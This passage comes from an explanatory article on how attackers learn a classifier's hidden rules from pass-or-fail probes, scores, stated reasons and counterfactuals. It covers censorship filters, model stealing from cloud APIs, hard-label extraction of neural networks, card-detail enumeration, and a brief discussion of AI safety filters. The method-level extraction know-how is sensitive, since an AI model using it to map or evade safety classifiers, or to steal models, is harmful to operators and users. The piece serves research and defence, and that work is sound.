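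This is strong evidence that pass-or-fail answers can expose rules on a large scale, since the researchers had no other access to the filters. Their list is probably incomplete, because they could find only rules whose keywords appeared in their test text. Their method also assumes that the filter looks for keywords. On Bing, it produced four apparent rules that the researchers think came from a machine-learning classifier for pornographic queries rather than from keyword rules. The number of rules is also a poor measure of how much a platform blocks. Baidu had 559 rules containing the character for "Xi" that restricted results to approved sites. Bing had only one, but it affected more searches because it applied to every query with that character.

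Xiong and Knockel (2019), in *An Efficient Method to Determine which Combination of Keywords Triggered Automatic Filtering*, counted the probes needed for a similar task on WeChat. The existing method took an average of 342.72 messages to find the keyword combination that got a news article blocked. They found that it also gave a wrong result in 44% of test cases, mainly because it missed keywords that occurred more than once. Their replacement, which borrows from group testing, took 35.47 messages. They developed it because WeChat had made accounts harder to register, which made it harder to send many probes. An operator who limits an attacker to a tenth as many probes may therefore gain little if the attacker has been probing inefficiently and can switch to a better method.

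### When almost everything fails

Bisection depends on the limits being ordered. If the bank instead accepted only one exact value of quantity 3, a rejection at 513 would rule out only that value, without showing whether the accepted value is higher or lower, and the attacker could need 1,023 probes instead of 10. Wang and Dughmi use a narrow accepted band on a line as their example of a rule that cannot be learned quickly even with freely chosen probes.

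An attacker can need far more probes when the classifier judges combinations of attributes. Angluin proves that if each request has n yes-or-no attributes and the classifier accepts exactly one of the $2^n$ combinations, identifying that combination can take $2^n - 1$ probes. For a string of 20 binary digits, that is the earlier figure of 1,048,575.

The proof uses an imaginary opponent who has not yet decided which combination to accept. The opponent answers "rejected" to every probe as long as at least two combinations remain untried. Each answer is consistent with a real classifier, because the accepted combination could be any of the untried ones. Each probe rules out at most one combination, so at least two are left after $2^n - 2$ probes. If the attacker stops there and names one of them, the opponent can choose another, so the attacker needs at least one more probe. A real operator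 has to fix the combination in advance, but whatever order the attacker uses, the fixed combination could be the one that comes last.

For 20 attributes, the counting bound is only 20 probes, but an attacker would need about half a million on average to find the accepted combination, and each extra attribute doubles the work. An attacker limited to 1,000 probes would have less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding the combination for 20 attributes.

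Even a very simple rule can take many probes to learn. Angluin's argument covers plain checklists, such as "attribute 1 must be yes, attribute 2 must be no" and so on through all 20. An attacker can find the bank's ten limits in 100 probes, although they have $2^{100}$ possible settings. The checklist has only $2^{20}$ possible settings but can take more than a million probes, because the attacker can predict almost every answer and so learns little from it.

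### What one accepted request changes

An attacker who already has one accepted request can learn such a checklist in 20 probes, even if some attributes don't matter and the attacker doesn't know which. Each of the 20 attributes could be required to be yes, required to be no, or ignored, so there are $3^{20}$, or about 3.5 billion, possible checklists. The attacker changes one attribute of the accepted request at a time. If the changed request fails, the classifier requires that attribute to have its original value. If it passes, the classifier ignores the attribute.

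Many classifiers offer more than one way to pass. A lender might approve applicants who have a job and a guarantor, and also applicants who have a job, a deposit and a long account history. Angluin gives a method for rules like this, in which an extra attribute never turns a pass into a fail. The learner starts from an accepted request, removes one attribute at a time, and leaves it out if the request still passes. The remaining attributes form one complete way to pass, and finding them takes at most one probe per attribute. For a rule with three ways to pass and 20 attributes, the learner needs at most 60 probes and three accepted requests, each of which passes in a way the learner hasn't found yet.

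An accepted request may not help the attacker if it passes in an already known way. Angluin shows this with attributes grouped into pairs, say 20 of them. The classifier accepts any request that has both attributes of some pair. It also accepts one secret selection with exactly one attribute from each pair. An attacker can produce any number of accepted requests by including a complete pair, but finding the secret selection can still take 1,048,575 probes.

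Diakonikolas and colleagues studied how many probes it takes to learn a linear rule. If the rarer verdict applies to a fraction p of requests, a learner may need about 1/p probes to see it once, and after that a number roughly proportional to the number of features. If one request in 10,000 is accepted, the first acceptance could take on the order of 10,000 probes. A learner who can get a few accepted examples from existing data can skip this search. These results assume that the features follow a bell-shaped distribution, and the 1/p estimate also assumes a little noise in the verdicts. Without noise, the learner could often find the rarer verdict quickly by sending extreme requests. At the bank, where rejections are the rarer verdict, a transfer with every quantity at 1,024 would almost certainly be rejected.

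Without an accepted example, there may be no guarantee. *What is Learnable in Valiant's Theory of the Learnable?* (2026) cites a proof that probes alone can learn only classes with finitely many rules, which excludes the class of linear rules over continuous quantities. If the learner doesn't know which requests are common, those that matter could all lie where it never probed.

Attackers can usually get an accepted example through legitimate use. A classifier that serves customers has to accept most of what they send, so anyone who can open an account and make a normal purchase can get one. A spammer can look at the mail that arrives in their own inbox. The exceptions are systems that the attacker has no legitimate way to use. A password check is an everyday example of Angluin's hard case, and it works because the people who know an accepted input keep it secret. A bank couldn't protect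 its transfers this way without rejecting nearly all of its customers.

### Interacting rules and unknown features

An attacker who starts from an accepted message and changes one feature at a time can get misleading results. The earlier SpamAssassin message matched three tests and passed with a total just below the threshold. A spammer who started from a blank message and tried each of the three properties separately would see three passes and might conclude that none of them matters. The attacker learns more by varying features in a message close to the threshold, where even a minor property can change the verdict. Bisection can find such a message.

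Rules can also interact. Suppose the bank lowers the limit on quantity 3 from 612 to 100 whenever quantity 7 is above 50. The attacker kept quantity 7 at 1 while testing quantity 3, so the limit of 612 they found is correct only when quantity 7 is 50 or less. They also found a limit of 75 on quantity 7. A transfer with quantity 3 at 400 and quantity 7 at 60 is below both of these limits, but it fails.

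The attacker can check for such an interaction with one more probe, a transfer with all ten quantities at their recovered limits. If it passes, and if raising a quantity never turns a rejection into an acceptance, then no such interaction exists. If it fails, the attacker can set some of the quantities back to 1 to find which ones are responsible, much as Citizen Lab searched for keywords that trigger a block together. Two more bisections would then find the values 50 and 100. Interactions between two or three features therefore add some work for an attacker but are not much of a barrier. But an interaction that depends on 20 exact conditions can be as hard to find as Angluin's hidden combination.

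Some filters violate the assumption that adding something to a request can only make it more likely to fail. Knockel and Ruan (2021), in *Measuring QQMail's automated email censorship in China*, found that certain keywords switch off the censorship of others. A long message containing a censored combination could therefore pass if it also contained the words that cancel the block, and a tester using group testing would wrongly clear every word in it. Knockel and Ruan found no clear reason for these exceptions, and many of the cancelling words were as politically sensitive as the combinations they unblocked, so an attacker would have been unlikely to guess them.

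Features the attacker doesn't know about can cause errors at any step. If the bank also considered the time of day, it might reject the first probe at 513 for a reason unrelated to quantity 3. As with a false answer, the attacker would then search the wrong range, see all nine later probes pass, and settle on 512 instead of 612. An unbroken run of passes is a warning sign, and repeating the probe at 513 at another time would expose the mistake. Citizen Lab suspected that some of its inconsistent results arose in a similar way, because different servers on the same platform were using slightly different lists.

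Repeating a probe doesn't help if the unknown feature never changes. If the bank sets lower limits for new accounts and the attacker probes only from new accounts, the answers will be consistent, but the recovered limits will be wrong for older accounts. Those limits will still be right for the attacker's own transfers, which may be all the attacker needs.

Someone can also know roughly what a filter examines and still be wrong about the details. Citizen Lab found that Weibo was censoring searches for the English word "potato" because it contains "pot", a slang term for marijuana. A journalist had noticed the censorship after Canada's prime minister, Justin Trudeau, argued publicly with Xi Jinping in 2022. A Chinese nickname for Trudeau means "little potato", but the censorship had nothing to do with him. The journalist had tested whole words, while the filter matched strings of letters.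 Citizen Lab's algorithm cuts text at any character, so it could find the actual rule without knowing where words begin and end.

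## Learned models: verdicts compared with scores

An attacker can work out a trained model's weights the same way as hand-written ones, by finding points on the boundary. If the model returns a score along with its verdict, the attacker may not have to look for the boundary.

### One score, one equation

Logistic regression is a simple and common kind of trained classifier. It adds up weighted features, as a linear rule does, along with a constant, and turns the total t into a probability:

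$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-t}}$$

A spam filter of this kind might reject a message if p, the estimated probability of spam, is at least 0.5, which happens when t is at least 0. A verdict shows only which side of 0 the total is on. A score shows the total itself, because anyone can reverse the formula:

$$t = \ln \frac{p}{1-p}$$

Since t is a weighted sum, each score gives the attacker one linear equation in the hidden numbers. With d features, these are d weights and a constant, so d + 1 scores are enough to find them if the equations are independent.

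Suppose the earlier filter, which rejects a message if 2a + 3b is at least 12, is a logistic regression with t = 0.2a + 0.3b − 1.2. Its boundary is the same. An attacker who knows the form of the model sends three messages.

| a | b | Verdict | Score | t |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | accepted | 0.2315 | −1.2 |
| 1 | 0 | accepted | 0.2689 | −1.0 |
| 0 | 1 | accepted | 0.2891 | −0.9 |

The first row gives the constant, −1.2. Raising a by 1 adds 0.2 to the total and raising b by 1 adds 0.3, so those are the weights. The attacker now has the whole model without having seen a rejection. With only the verdicts, the attacker would have learned almost nothing from the same three probes and would have needed about 20 probes to find two boundary points by bisection. The scores also reveal the scale of the weights, which verdicts can't.

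Rounding the scores gives the bank or the mail provider limited protection, because an attacker can reduce the rounding error by spreading out the probes. If the filter rounded its scores to two decimals, an attacker using these three probes would place the boundary at a = 5.65 instead of 6 when b is zero. With a at 10 in the second message and b at 10 in the third, the attacker would place it at 6.02 with the same rounding.

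### Cloud services in 2016

Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, tested this on cloud services that let customers train a model and, on some services, charge others to query it. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and BigML all returned precise confidence scores. The researchers trained models on public data and then recovered them from the answers to their queries, mostly on their own machines but also through Amazon's and BigML's live services. The table gives the average number of probes they used.

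| Model | With scores | With verdicts only |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, two classes | 41 (no errors found) | 2,050 using boundary points, or 827 for a 99% match |
| Logistic regression, three or more classes | 260 (no errors found) | 26,000 for a 99.9% match |
| Neural network with 20 hidden neurons | 5,410 for a 99.9% match | 108,200 for a 98–99% match |

At Google's prices, the 41 probes would have cost less than ten cents.

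The factor of 50 in the first row is close to the ratio of bits per answer. A verdict gives at most one bit, while a score with 16 significant digits, as Amazon returned, can give about 53. The factor varies because an attacker who accepts a less precise copy needs fewer verdicts. The 827-probe copies came from a method that trains a copy on the answers so far, sends new probes where the copy is least certain, and trains it again.

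Scores can also help when they don't form equations. A decision tree sorts requests into branches by testing their features, and all requests on the same branch get the same score. Tramèr and colleagues used the score to identify the branch. If changing one feature changes the score, the request has moved to another branch, even if the verdict is the same. They recovered every branch of a 26-branch credit tree on BigML with 1,150 probes. This works badly when many branches share a score. On a tree with 193 branches but only 28 distinct combinations of verdict and score, the basic method's copy matched the original on 92% of test cases.

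Rounding the scores protected classification trees better than it protected models attacked by equation solving. Rounding to three or four decimals severely weakened the attack on most of the trees, because more branches then had the same score. For models with several classes, rounding to four decimals did not affect equation solving, and rounding to two made it less accurate but still far better than learning from verdicts.

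The natural response was to stop returning scores. Tramèr and colleagues had already shown that, for simple models, this slows an attacker down but does not stop them. It looked more promising for neural networks, where their more sophisticated verdict-only methods did little better than random probes. Over the next few years, researchers found ways to recover the weights of larger networks, but these relied on the raw numbers that a network produces before choosing a label. *Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2024) reports that several of these researchers described withholding those numbers as a defense, and then presents the first attack to recover such networks from labels alone.

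### Reading a network from its boundary

These attacks apply to ReLU networks, which consist of layers of the neurons described earlier. A neuron is on when the weighted sum of its inputs, plus a constant, is positive, and off otherwise. The network is linear wherever no neuron switches on or off, so its boundary consists of flat pieces joined at bends.

An attacker can locate a neuron by finding a bend in the boundary, as a filter with one such neuron shows. Suppose the filter adds a and b, then adds twice the amount by which a exceeds 4, and rejects a message if the total is at least 10. The neuron outputs zero until a exceeds 4, so the boundary is the line a + b = 10 below that value and 3a + b = 18 above it. An attacker uses bisection to find boundary points at (1, 9), (3, 7), (5, 3) and (5.5, 1.5). The line through the first two meets the line through the last two at (4, 6), so the attacker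 has found a point where the hidden neuron switches from verdicts alone.

Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues (2024), in *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting*, turned this idea into a general method. In outline, it has five steps:

1. Take two inputs with different labels and bisect between them to find a boundary point.
2. Move in a straight line along the flat piece of boundary until the boundary bends away, which means that a neuron has switched.
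3. Measure the tilt of the flat pieces on both sides of the bend, by changing one input value slightly at a time and bisecting back to the boundary.
4. Group the bends that come from the same neuron and solve for its weights.
5. Work out on which side of the bend the neuron is on.

The third step uses many probes because it needs a separate bisection for nearly every input value. An explanation that listed each feature's influence on the result could give the same tilt in one answer.

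The fourth step is necessary because one bend doesn't fully describe a neuron. In the example, a neuron that switches along any line through (4, 6) could have caused the bend. A second bend from the same neuron, elsewhere on the boundary, would identify the line. Bends from two different neurons give equations with no common solution, so the attacker can tell which bends come from the same neuron. Combining those bends gives the neuron's weights up to a multiplier, which may be negative.

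The fifth step determines the sign of that multiplier. When a neuron is on, its changes pass through to later layers, so neurons there tend to switch sooner. The attacker moves along the boundary in both directions from a bend and notes which direction reaches a bend from a later layer first. One comparison can mislead, so the attacker repeats the test at other bends and takes a majority vote, using about 10 to 1,000 tests depending on the neuron.

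Once the attacker has the first layer, they can compute its outputs and treat the second layer as if it were the first.

### From four neurons to 832

Chen and colleagues could recover only very small networks because their method had to guess which neurons were on. They estimate that it takes about $n \times 2^{n^2+n+k}$ steps for n neurons in k hidden layers. Four neurons in two layers take about 17 million steps, but ten neurons in two layers would take about $5 \times 10^{34}$. Their estimate for the number of probes also doubles with each extra neuron, although Carlini and colleagues describe it as polynomial. The largest network they attacked had about 100,000 parameters, but none had more than four hidden neurons, so most of those parameters must have been weights on a very large number of inputs.

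Carlini and colleagues argue that the number of probes and the computing time their method needs are both polynomial, meaning they grow no faster than some fixed power of the network's size, instead of multiplying with each added neuron. They tried the method on a network that sorts small color photographs into ten classes, with 832 hidden neurons in four layers and 935,370 parameters. Guessing the signs for one of its 256-neuron layers would have meant trying $2^{256}$ combinations. Their method got every sign right and recovered most weights to at least 18 bits of precision. On a 256-core machine, finding the weights took about 16 hours and finding the signs about 8.5 hours.

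An outsider could not have carried out this attack. The researchers assumed perfect knowledge of the earlier layers whenever they attacked a later one. They calculated the tilt of the boundary from inside the network instead of measuring it with probes, and they left out the time needed to group the bends, which they estimated at weeks for a simple implementation. The experiment provides good evidence that the steps work, but little evidence of the resources the whole attack would require.

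### Neurons that never switch

The method works only if the attacker can observe every neuron switching between on and off. In the small filter above, if a were above 4 in every message, the neuron would always be on and the boundary would be the single line 3a + b = 18, with no bend. Ito, Miura and Todo (2025), in *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?*, argue that this is a serious problem in deep networks. An always-on neuron still feeds the next layer, so an attacker who leaves it out gets that layer's inputs wrong, and collecting more bends doesn't remove the error. Leaving out a neuron that is always off causes no error, because it contributes nothing to the next layer.

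Researchers trained networks with 20 layers, most of them 256 neurons wide, to recognize handwritten digits and items of clothing, and recorded how often each neuron switched on random inputs. For the neurons that switched least often, the chance of seeing a switch fell roughly exponentially with depth. If a neuron turns off for one random input in a billion, an attacker needs about a billion inputs to see it turn off once. The researchers conclude that the attack is not always polynomial, and that it is impossible if a neuron never switches.

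Carlini and colleagues acknowledged that their attack could fail in extreme cases but thought such cases unlikely in normally trained networks. Their network had only four hidden layers, so the two sets of results are compatible. Ito and colleagues have the stronger case on exact recovery of deep networks, but they measured the exponential effort on random inputs and didn't prove that every strategy requires it.

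The paper also describes a way around the problem. An always-on neuron only passes on a weighted sum, so the attacker can fold it into the next layer and recover the two together. In the small filter, this amounts to learning 3a + b = 18 without knowing that a neuron was involved. In a test on a layer of 256 neurons, 13 of them always on, the method recovered the combined effect of the 13 almost exactly. The copy is not exact, but it can go wrong only on inputs that switch off a neuron treated as always on, and such inputs are extremely rare.

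### Working attacks in 2026

Two papers from 2026 show how much the attack requires when the researchers have to rely on probes. Zirui Chen (a different Chen) and others developed a much faster way to group the bends. In *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks* (Chen, Tang and colleagues, 2026), they attack a digit-recognition network with 64 inputs and four hidden layers of 64 neurons. They needed about 21 million probes to find the weights of the first layer, up to sign, and 1.8 billion for the second. For the third layer they used 4.9 billion probes and stopped at 26 of the 64 neurons. Each layer has 4,160 parameters, so the first took about 5,000 probes per parameter and the second more than 430,000. A logistic regression needs one probe per parameter with scores and about 50 without.

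In the same paper, Zirui Chen and colleagues also attacked a more realistic design, LeNet-5, an early image-recognition network. They used 2.1 billion verdicts to recover its image-processing layers. An earlier attack they cite used the raw outputs from about 164 million probes to recover the same layers. The attack with verdicts used about 13 times as many probes, a much smaller gap than the factor of 50 or 100 for logistic regression, though the two attacks differ in other ways. The raw outputs of a network with several layers are not a set of simple equations, so an attacker who has them must still search for the places where neurons switch.

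In September 2026, Ito, Miura and Todo reported in *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* what they believe is the first complete recovery of trained deep networks from verdicts alone. Their method finds the signs by comparing tilts the attacker has already measured, so this step usually needs no extra probes. The networks had four or six hidden layers of 16 neurons each. The copies agreed with the originals on more than 98% of 100,000 test inputs, which were random numbers rather than pictures of digits or clothes. Ito and colleagues note that Carlini's team had also added a complete attack to their paper, but on a network with artificially constructed weights. *Normal Alignment* (2026) describes another way of finding the signs in polynomial time.

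So the polynomial claim has held up better than the 2025 criticism suggested, at least for small networks and for copies that are allowed rare errors. But it is less encouraging for an attacker than it sounds, because a polynomial number of probes can still be billions for a network with 256 hidden neurons.

### The distance to a deployed classifier

Recovering the first layer of Zirui Chen's small network took 21 million probes, more than the 16 million exchanges that Anthropic attributed to three competing laboratories. A classifier built on a language model can have billions of parameters, and if the number of probes per parameter kept rising with depth as it did in that experiment, recovering its weights this way would be hopeless. Such models also contain components that aren't piecewise linear, so the method would have to be changed to work on them. The attacks described here assume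 that the attacker knows the number of layers and neurons, though *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture Assumption* (2026) addresses that restriction.

These attacks are also harder to use against classifiers that read text, such as AI safety filters and most spam filters. To measure the tilt of the boundary, an attacker has to change one input value by a tiny amount, but there is nothing partway between two words. Even ordinary image files allow only 256 levels per color in each pixel, while the published attacks assume that the attacker can send any number.

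They also assume that the network computes with high precision. Ito and colleagues warned in 2025 that small numerical errors build up from layer to layer, and left open whether the attack could work reliably under realistic conditions. Operators often run large models at 16 bits or fewer to save money, which makes the boundary slightly jagged at small scales. An attacker would have trouble telling a bend caused by a neuron from one caused by rounding.

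Finally, the model must stay the same until the attacker finishes. Tramèr and colleagues measured a delay of about a tenth of a second per query on Amazon's service. At that speed, the 41 probes needed for a logistic regression that returns scores take about four seconds. The 1.8 billion needed for the second layer of the 64-neuron-wide network would take nearly six years if sent one at a time. Sending them in parallel would shorten this, but if the operator retrained the model in the meantime, the attacker would have bends from two different networks and equations that were inconsistent with each other.

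## Learning from stated reasons

An attacker who gets only verdicts has to test the bank's limits one at a time, because a rejection doesn't show which quantity caused it. Finding all ten limits therefore takes 100 probes. If the bank gives reasons, the attacker can test several quantities in the same transfer.

### The ten limits with reasons

The bank reveals the most if it states every exceeded limit. The attacker can then learn all ten limits from one transfer with every quantity at 1,024, the top of the range. The reply lists every limit below 1,024, and any quantity missing from the list has a limit of exactly 1,024. A counterfactual, the nearest transfer that would have passed, reveals just as much because it has every quantity exactly at its limit.

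If the bank states only one exceeded limit per rejection, the attacker needs at most ten probes. The first is the same transfer, with all ten quantities at 1,024. The bank replies that the limit on quantity 3 is 612, so the attacker lowers quantity 3 to 612 and sends the transfer again. Each rejection reveals another limit. If a transfer passes before the bank has stated all ten limits, the remaining limits must be 1,024.

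Ten probes are also enough if the bank names all the failed rules but gives no numbers, because the attacker can run ten bisections at once, and each reply halves the range of possible limits for every quantity. The attacker first sets every quantity to 513. The bank's list of failed rules includes quantity 7, whose limit is 75, but not quantity 3, whose limit is 612, so the attacker next sets quantity 7 to 257 and quantity 3 to 769.

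The case where the bank names a single failed rule is the hardest to solve. Each probe has 11 possible answers, which gives the floor of 29 probes, but an attacker could reach it only if all 11 answers stayed about equally likely throughout. That becomes impossible once some limits are known and the other ranges are narrow.

A simple method takes at most 55 probes, no matter which failed rule the bank names. The attacker works out which hundred each limit falls in, then which ten, then the exact number. To find the hundreds, the attacker raises all the quantities together to 101, then 201, and so on up to 1,001. If the bank rejects the transfer at 101 and names quantity 7, that limit must be between 1 and 100. The attacker returns quantity 7 to a safe value and continues with the other nine. Each quantity causes at most one rejection and each level produces at most one pass, so this stage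 takes at most 19 probes. The tens and units stages take at most 18 probes each.

| Content of a rejection | No strategy can guarantee all ten limits with fewer than | A simple strategy needs at most |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict only, or a category that covers all ten rules | 100 | 100 |
| Name of one failed rule | 29 | 55 |
| Names of all failed rules | 10 | 10 |
| One exceeded limit | 10 | 10 |
| All exceeded limits, or the nearest passing transfer | 1 | 1 |

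An operator might name the failed rules but withhold the numbers to protect them. In this example, an attacker who gets a full list of failed rules without any numbers finishes as quickly as one whose bank states one exact limit at a time.

### Joint and separate searches

In the bank example, reasons save the attacker at most 99 probes because the attacker can easily test each limit separately. If nine quantities are held at 1, only the tenth can cause a rejection. Reasons help far more when the attacker has no safe setting to start from.

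If a classifier accepts exactly one combination of 20 yes-or-no attributes, an attacker who sees only pass-or-fail verdicts may need 1,048,575 probes to find it. If each rejection lists all the wrong attributes, the attacker can find it after one probe by changing every attribute on the list. If each rejection names only one wrong attribute, 20 probes are enough.

With a bare verdict, the attacker has to get all 20 attributes right at once before the answer changes. If each attribute has two possible values, there are 2^20 combinations, or about a million. If the classifier also reports which attributes are wrong, the attacker can settle each one separately, in at most two tries. An attacker who already has an accepted request can get the same benefit by changing one attribute at a time, so a stated reason can substitute for an accepted request.

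### Payment cards

An attacker can also split a joint search without stated reasons if different systems check different parts of the same secret. In *Does The Online Card Payment Landscape Unwittingly Facilitate Fraud?*, Ali, Arief and colleagues (2017) reported this weakness in online card payments. They surveyed 389 popular payment sites and tested it on their own cards.

Banks typically issue cards for up to five years, so a card's expiry date has at most 60 likely values. Its three-digit security code has 1,000 possible values. If every merchant checked the two together, someone guessing both could need 60 × 1,000 = 60,000 attempts. But some merchants checked the date without the code, so a guesser could find the date first and then the code, in at most 60 + 1,000 = 1,060 attempts. Ali and colleagues describe the shorter attack as practical and the longer one as close to impractical.

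Each merchant answered only pass or fail, but merchants checked different fields, so an attacker could compare their answers to learn which field was wrong, just as if a message had named it. No merchant could fix this alone. After the researchers warned 36 of the affected sites, two added a check of the customer's address. The researchers thought this could weaken the system as a whole, because it gave attackers another field to confirm separately.

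They proposed that merchants all check the same fields, which would again force an attacker to guess those fields together, or that payment networks watch for repeated failures on one card across all merchants. Mastercard's network already did this and detected the guessing after fewer than ten attempts, while Visa's did not.

Visa has since adopted at least some of the centralized remedy. Visa (2021) reminded banks and payment processors to detect and block this kind of guessing, which the industry calls "enumeration attacks". Visa's *Spring 2026 Biannual Threats Report* (2026) says the number of separate attacks blocked at the network level rose 13% over six months, which could reflect better detection or simply more attacks. The fall in losses is better evidence of progress. Help Net Security's *The new economics of fraud* reports that losses from enumeration were 16% lower in the second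 half of 2025 than a year earlier. But guessing remains an important source of stolen card details. Visa's *Biannual Threats Report* (2025) analyzed payment data recovered from two criminal marketplaces and linked 85–93% of the exposed accounts to enumeration attacks at least a year old.

### Learning from named features

A classifier may use thousands or millions of features, but only a few affect any one decision. A learner who sees only verdicts has to work out from them which features matter. Machine learning researchers have studied how much easier this becomes when a teacher names a relevant feature with each correction. They wanted to help people train classifiers, but the mathematics also applies to an attacker whose "teacher" is the system under attack.

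Dasgupta, Dey and colleagues (2018) set out the theory in *Learning from discriminative feature feedback*. The learner labels examples one at a time, each time citing an earlier example as similar. If the label is wrong, the teacher gives the right one and a feature that separates the two examples. In their illustration, the learner classifies a seahorse as a mammal because it resembles a horse. The teacher replies that it is a fish and that the distinguishing feature is "lives in water".

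This feature only has to separate a group of fish that includes seahorses from a group of mammals that includes horses. It doesn't separate all fish from all mammals, since whales live in water too. The theory assumes that all examples fall into m such groups, each with a single label, and that one feature can separate any two groups with different labels.

Under these assumptions, the learner makes at most m² mistakes, however many features there are. The learner keeps a list of rules, each made up of features the teacher has named. After each mistake, the learner either starts a new rule or adds one feature to an existing rule. There is never more than one rule per group, so there are at most m rules. Each added feature permanently excludes at least one group from a rule, so no rule has more than m features. With at most m rules of at most m features each, the learner can make at most m²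 mistakes.

The total number of features does not enter the calculation because the learner uses only features that the teacher has named. In a small test with 101 animals, seven classes and 21 features, the learner made 14 mistakes before it classified every animal correctly.

Dasgupta and colleagues also give a two-class version closer to a filter's rule list. If a filter blocks anything that matches one of 50 rules, and each rule combines three conditions, the learner makes at most 50 × (3 + 1) = 200 mistakes. The limit is the same whether the filter's author chose from a thousand possible conditions or a million. Rule lists of this form are computationally hard to learn in general from labels alone.

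*Robust Learning from Discriminative Feature Feedback* (Dasgupta and Sabato, 2020) proves that no method can do fundamentally better than m² in the original setting. Reasons therefore remove the dependence on the number of features but not on the complexity of the rule.

*Discriminative Feature Feedback with General Teacher Classes* (Bar Oz, Lechner and Sabato, 2025) gives the largest gap between learning with and without reasons. Its examples have infinitely many yes-or-no attributes, one of which, unknown to the learner, determines the label. Without reasons, a learner can be made to err in every round forever, because infinitely many attributes always fit the labels so far. With reasons, the learner needs only one mistake to find the attribute. It predicts "no" each time and cites an example in which every attribute is "no". When the prediction is wrong, the teacher has to name an attribute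 that separates the new example from the cited one, which in this setting is the attribute that determines the label.

Bar Oz and colleagues also show that a reason doesn't help the learner if the feature the teacher gives applies only to the current example. The learner then makes as many mistakes as it would with labels alone.

Unlike this learner, an attacker can choose the examples. If a word filter's vocabulary grows from a thousand words to a million, an attacker who can write any message needs only about ten more probes per banned word, so not depending on the number of features is a modest advantage. This advantage is much greater for an attacker who can't compose requests freely, such as someone testing stolen cards.

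A NIPS review of *Learning from discriminative feature feedback* (2018) objected that the method seemed to shift the whole effort of building the model to the user, who acts as the teacher. This is a reasonable criticism of a training method, but an attacker benefits from that shift when the teacher is a bank's own explanation system.

### One counterfactual for a linear rule

A counterfactual can reveal more than a feature's name, because it shows how much each feature would have to change for the input to pass. Suppose a lender accepts an application if a weighted total of two features, x and y, reaches a threshold. An attacker applies with both features at zero. The lender rejects the application and replies that the nearest passing application is (3, 4).

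If "nearest" means ordinary straight-line distance, the shortest path to a straight boundary meets it at a right angle, so the direction of the change gives the ratio of the weights, 3 to 4. The suggested application also lies on the boundary, and its total is 3 × 3 + 4 × 4 = 25, so the boundary is 3x + 4y = 25. The attacker has found it exactly with one probe.

The same reasoning works for any number of features. With verdicts alone, a rule with 50 features took about 500 probes to learn approximately. Otto, Kurtz and colleagues (2026) prove in *Linear Model Extraction via Factual and Counterfactual Queries* that one counterfactual is enough to recover the boundary exactly under any smooth measure of distance. "Smooth" means that the points at a given distance from the start form a surface without corners, as a circle does. The result also covers logistic regression, because its boundary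 is linear.

Some common measures aren't smooth. If the lender measures distance by adding up the changes in the features, the points at a given distance form a diamond, and the boundary usually touches it at a corner. From (0, 0), the lender would then suggest (0, 6.25), because raising y alone reaches the threshold with the smallest total change. Many boundaries could touch the diamond at that corner, so the attacker learns one point on the boundary and that y has at least as much weight as x, but not the ratio of their weights. A second application, at (8, 0), gets the reply (8, 0.25). The line through the two suggested points is 3x + 4y = 25.

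For p features, Otto and colleagues give a procedure that recovers the boundary with p + 1 counterfactuals under such a measure, provided that the first request isn't already on the boundary. For 50 features, the procedure takes 51 answers instead of one. In this case, an explanation that changes one feature reveals less than one that changes all 50 slightly, and a customer would probably also find it easier to act on.

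A lender may not want to suggest an application that only just passes, because a small change in the model could lead to its rejection. A robust counterfactual leaves a margin, so that any application within a set distance of the suggestion would also pass. With a margin of 1, the lender in the first example would suggest (3.6, 4.8), which is six units from the start instead of five. An attacker who knows the margin can subtract one unit to recover (3, 4). Even without knowing the margin, an attacker still has the ratio of the weights and can find the threshold by bisecting along a single line.

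Otto and colleagues conclude that robust answers make a model harder to extract because the attacker also needs a verdict on each original request. They count each verdict as a separate query, which doubles the number of queries. But a message such as "Declined, but this would have passed" already includes that verdict, so a system that sends such messages loses most of the extra protection.

An attacker can also use answers to requests that someone else chose. If a linear rule accepts request A and rejects request B, it must also reject every request beyond B on the straight line from A through B. Otto and colleagues show how to combine such facts to calculate efficiently which other verdicts are certain. An exact counterfactual makes many more verdicts certain, because every request closer to the original than the suggested change must get the same verdict as the original. An attacker with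 a few old rejection letters could check some planned requests this way without sending a probe.

### Decision trees

One counterfactual can reveal one of a decision tree's splits exactly, but not the whole tree, because a tree doesn't have a single straight boundary. Khouna, Ferry and Vidal (2025) use this to build an attack in *From Counterfactuals to Trees*.

Their algorithm starts at the center of the space of possible requests and asks for the nearest request with a different verdict. In their worked example, the center is (0.5, 0.5) and the answer is (0.5, 0.4). Only the second feature has changed, so the tree must have a split on that feature at 0.4. The attacker divides the space at that value and repeats the process in each part. If a part contains no request with a different verdict, the attacker knows the verdict for all of it. Once the attacker knows the verdict for every part,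 the copy agrees with the original on every possible request.

The attack also works on random forests, which combine the votes of many trees. Khouna and colleagues tested it on forests trained on COMPAS, a set of records about criminal defendants.

| Trees in the forest | Average number of nodes | Average queries for a perfect copy |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 487 | 74 |
| 25 | 4,569 | 139 |
| 50 | 9,151 | 148 |
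| 100 | 6,855 | 130 |

For comparison, two older methods used 3,000 queries to train copies of the classifier on counterfactuals. The copies agreed with the original on 98–100% of test cases, but the attacker could not be sure that they agreed on every input.

The query counts are so low partly because the COMPAS data has only five features, three of them binary. With so few features, a forest with thousands of nodes has many redundant nodes, and its boundary can be quite simple. In the worst case, each added feature multiplies the number of regions. Ten splits on each of two features can create 121 regions, and ten splits on each of five features can create 161,051. If neighboring regions have different verdicts, the attacker needs at least one query in each. On data with about 40 features, the attack's advantage over an earlier method was smaller for large trees.

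The attack also assumes an unusual service, one that always returns the nearest counterfactual and searches only within the region the attacker specifies. A lender that sends each applicant one suggestion doesn't let them specify a region, and probably doesn't always return the nearest counterfactual either. These results therefore apply most directly to a service that lets users set ranges for each feature and recalculates the explanation on request.

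### Gradient explanations

Another common kind of explanation shows how much each feature raised or lowered the result. For an image classifier, this is often a saliency map, which highlights the pixels that mattered most. Many saliency maps start from the gradient, which lists how much each input influences the output.

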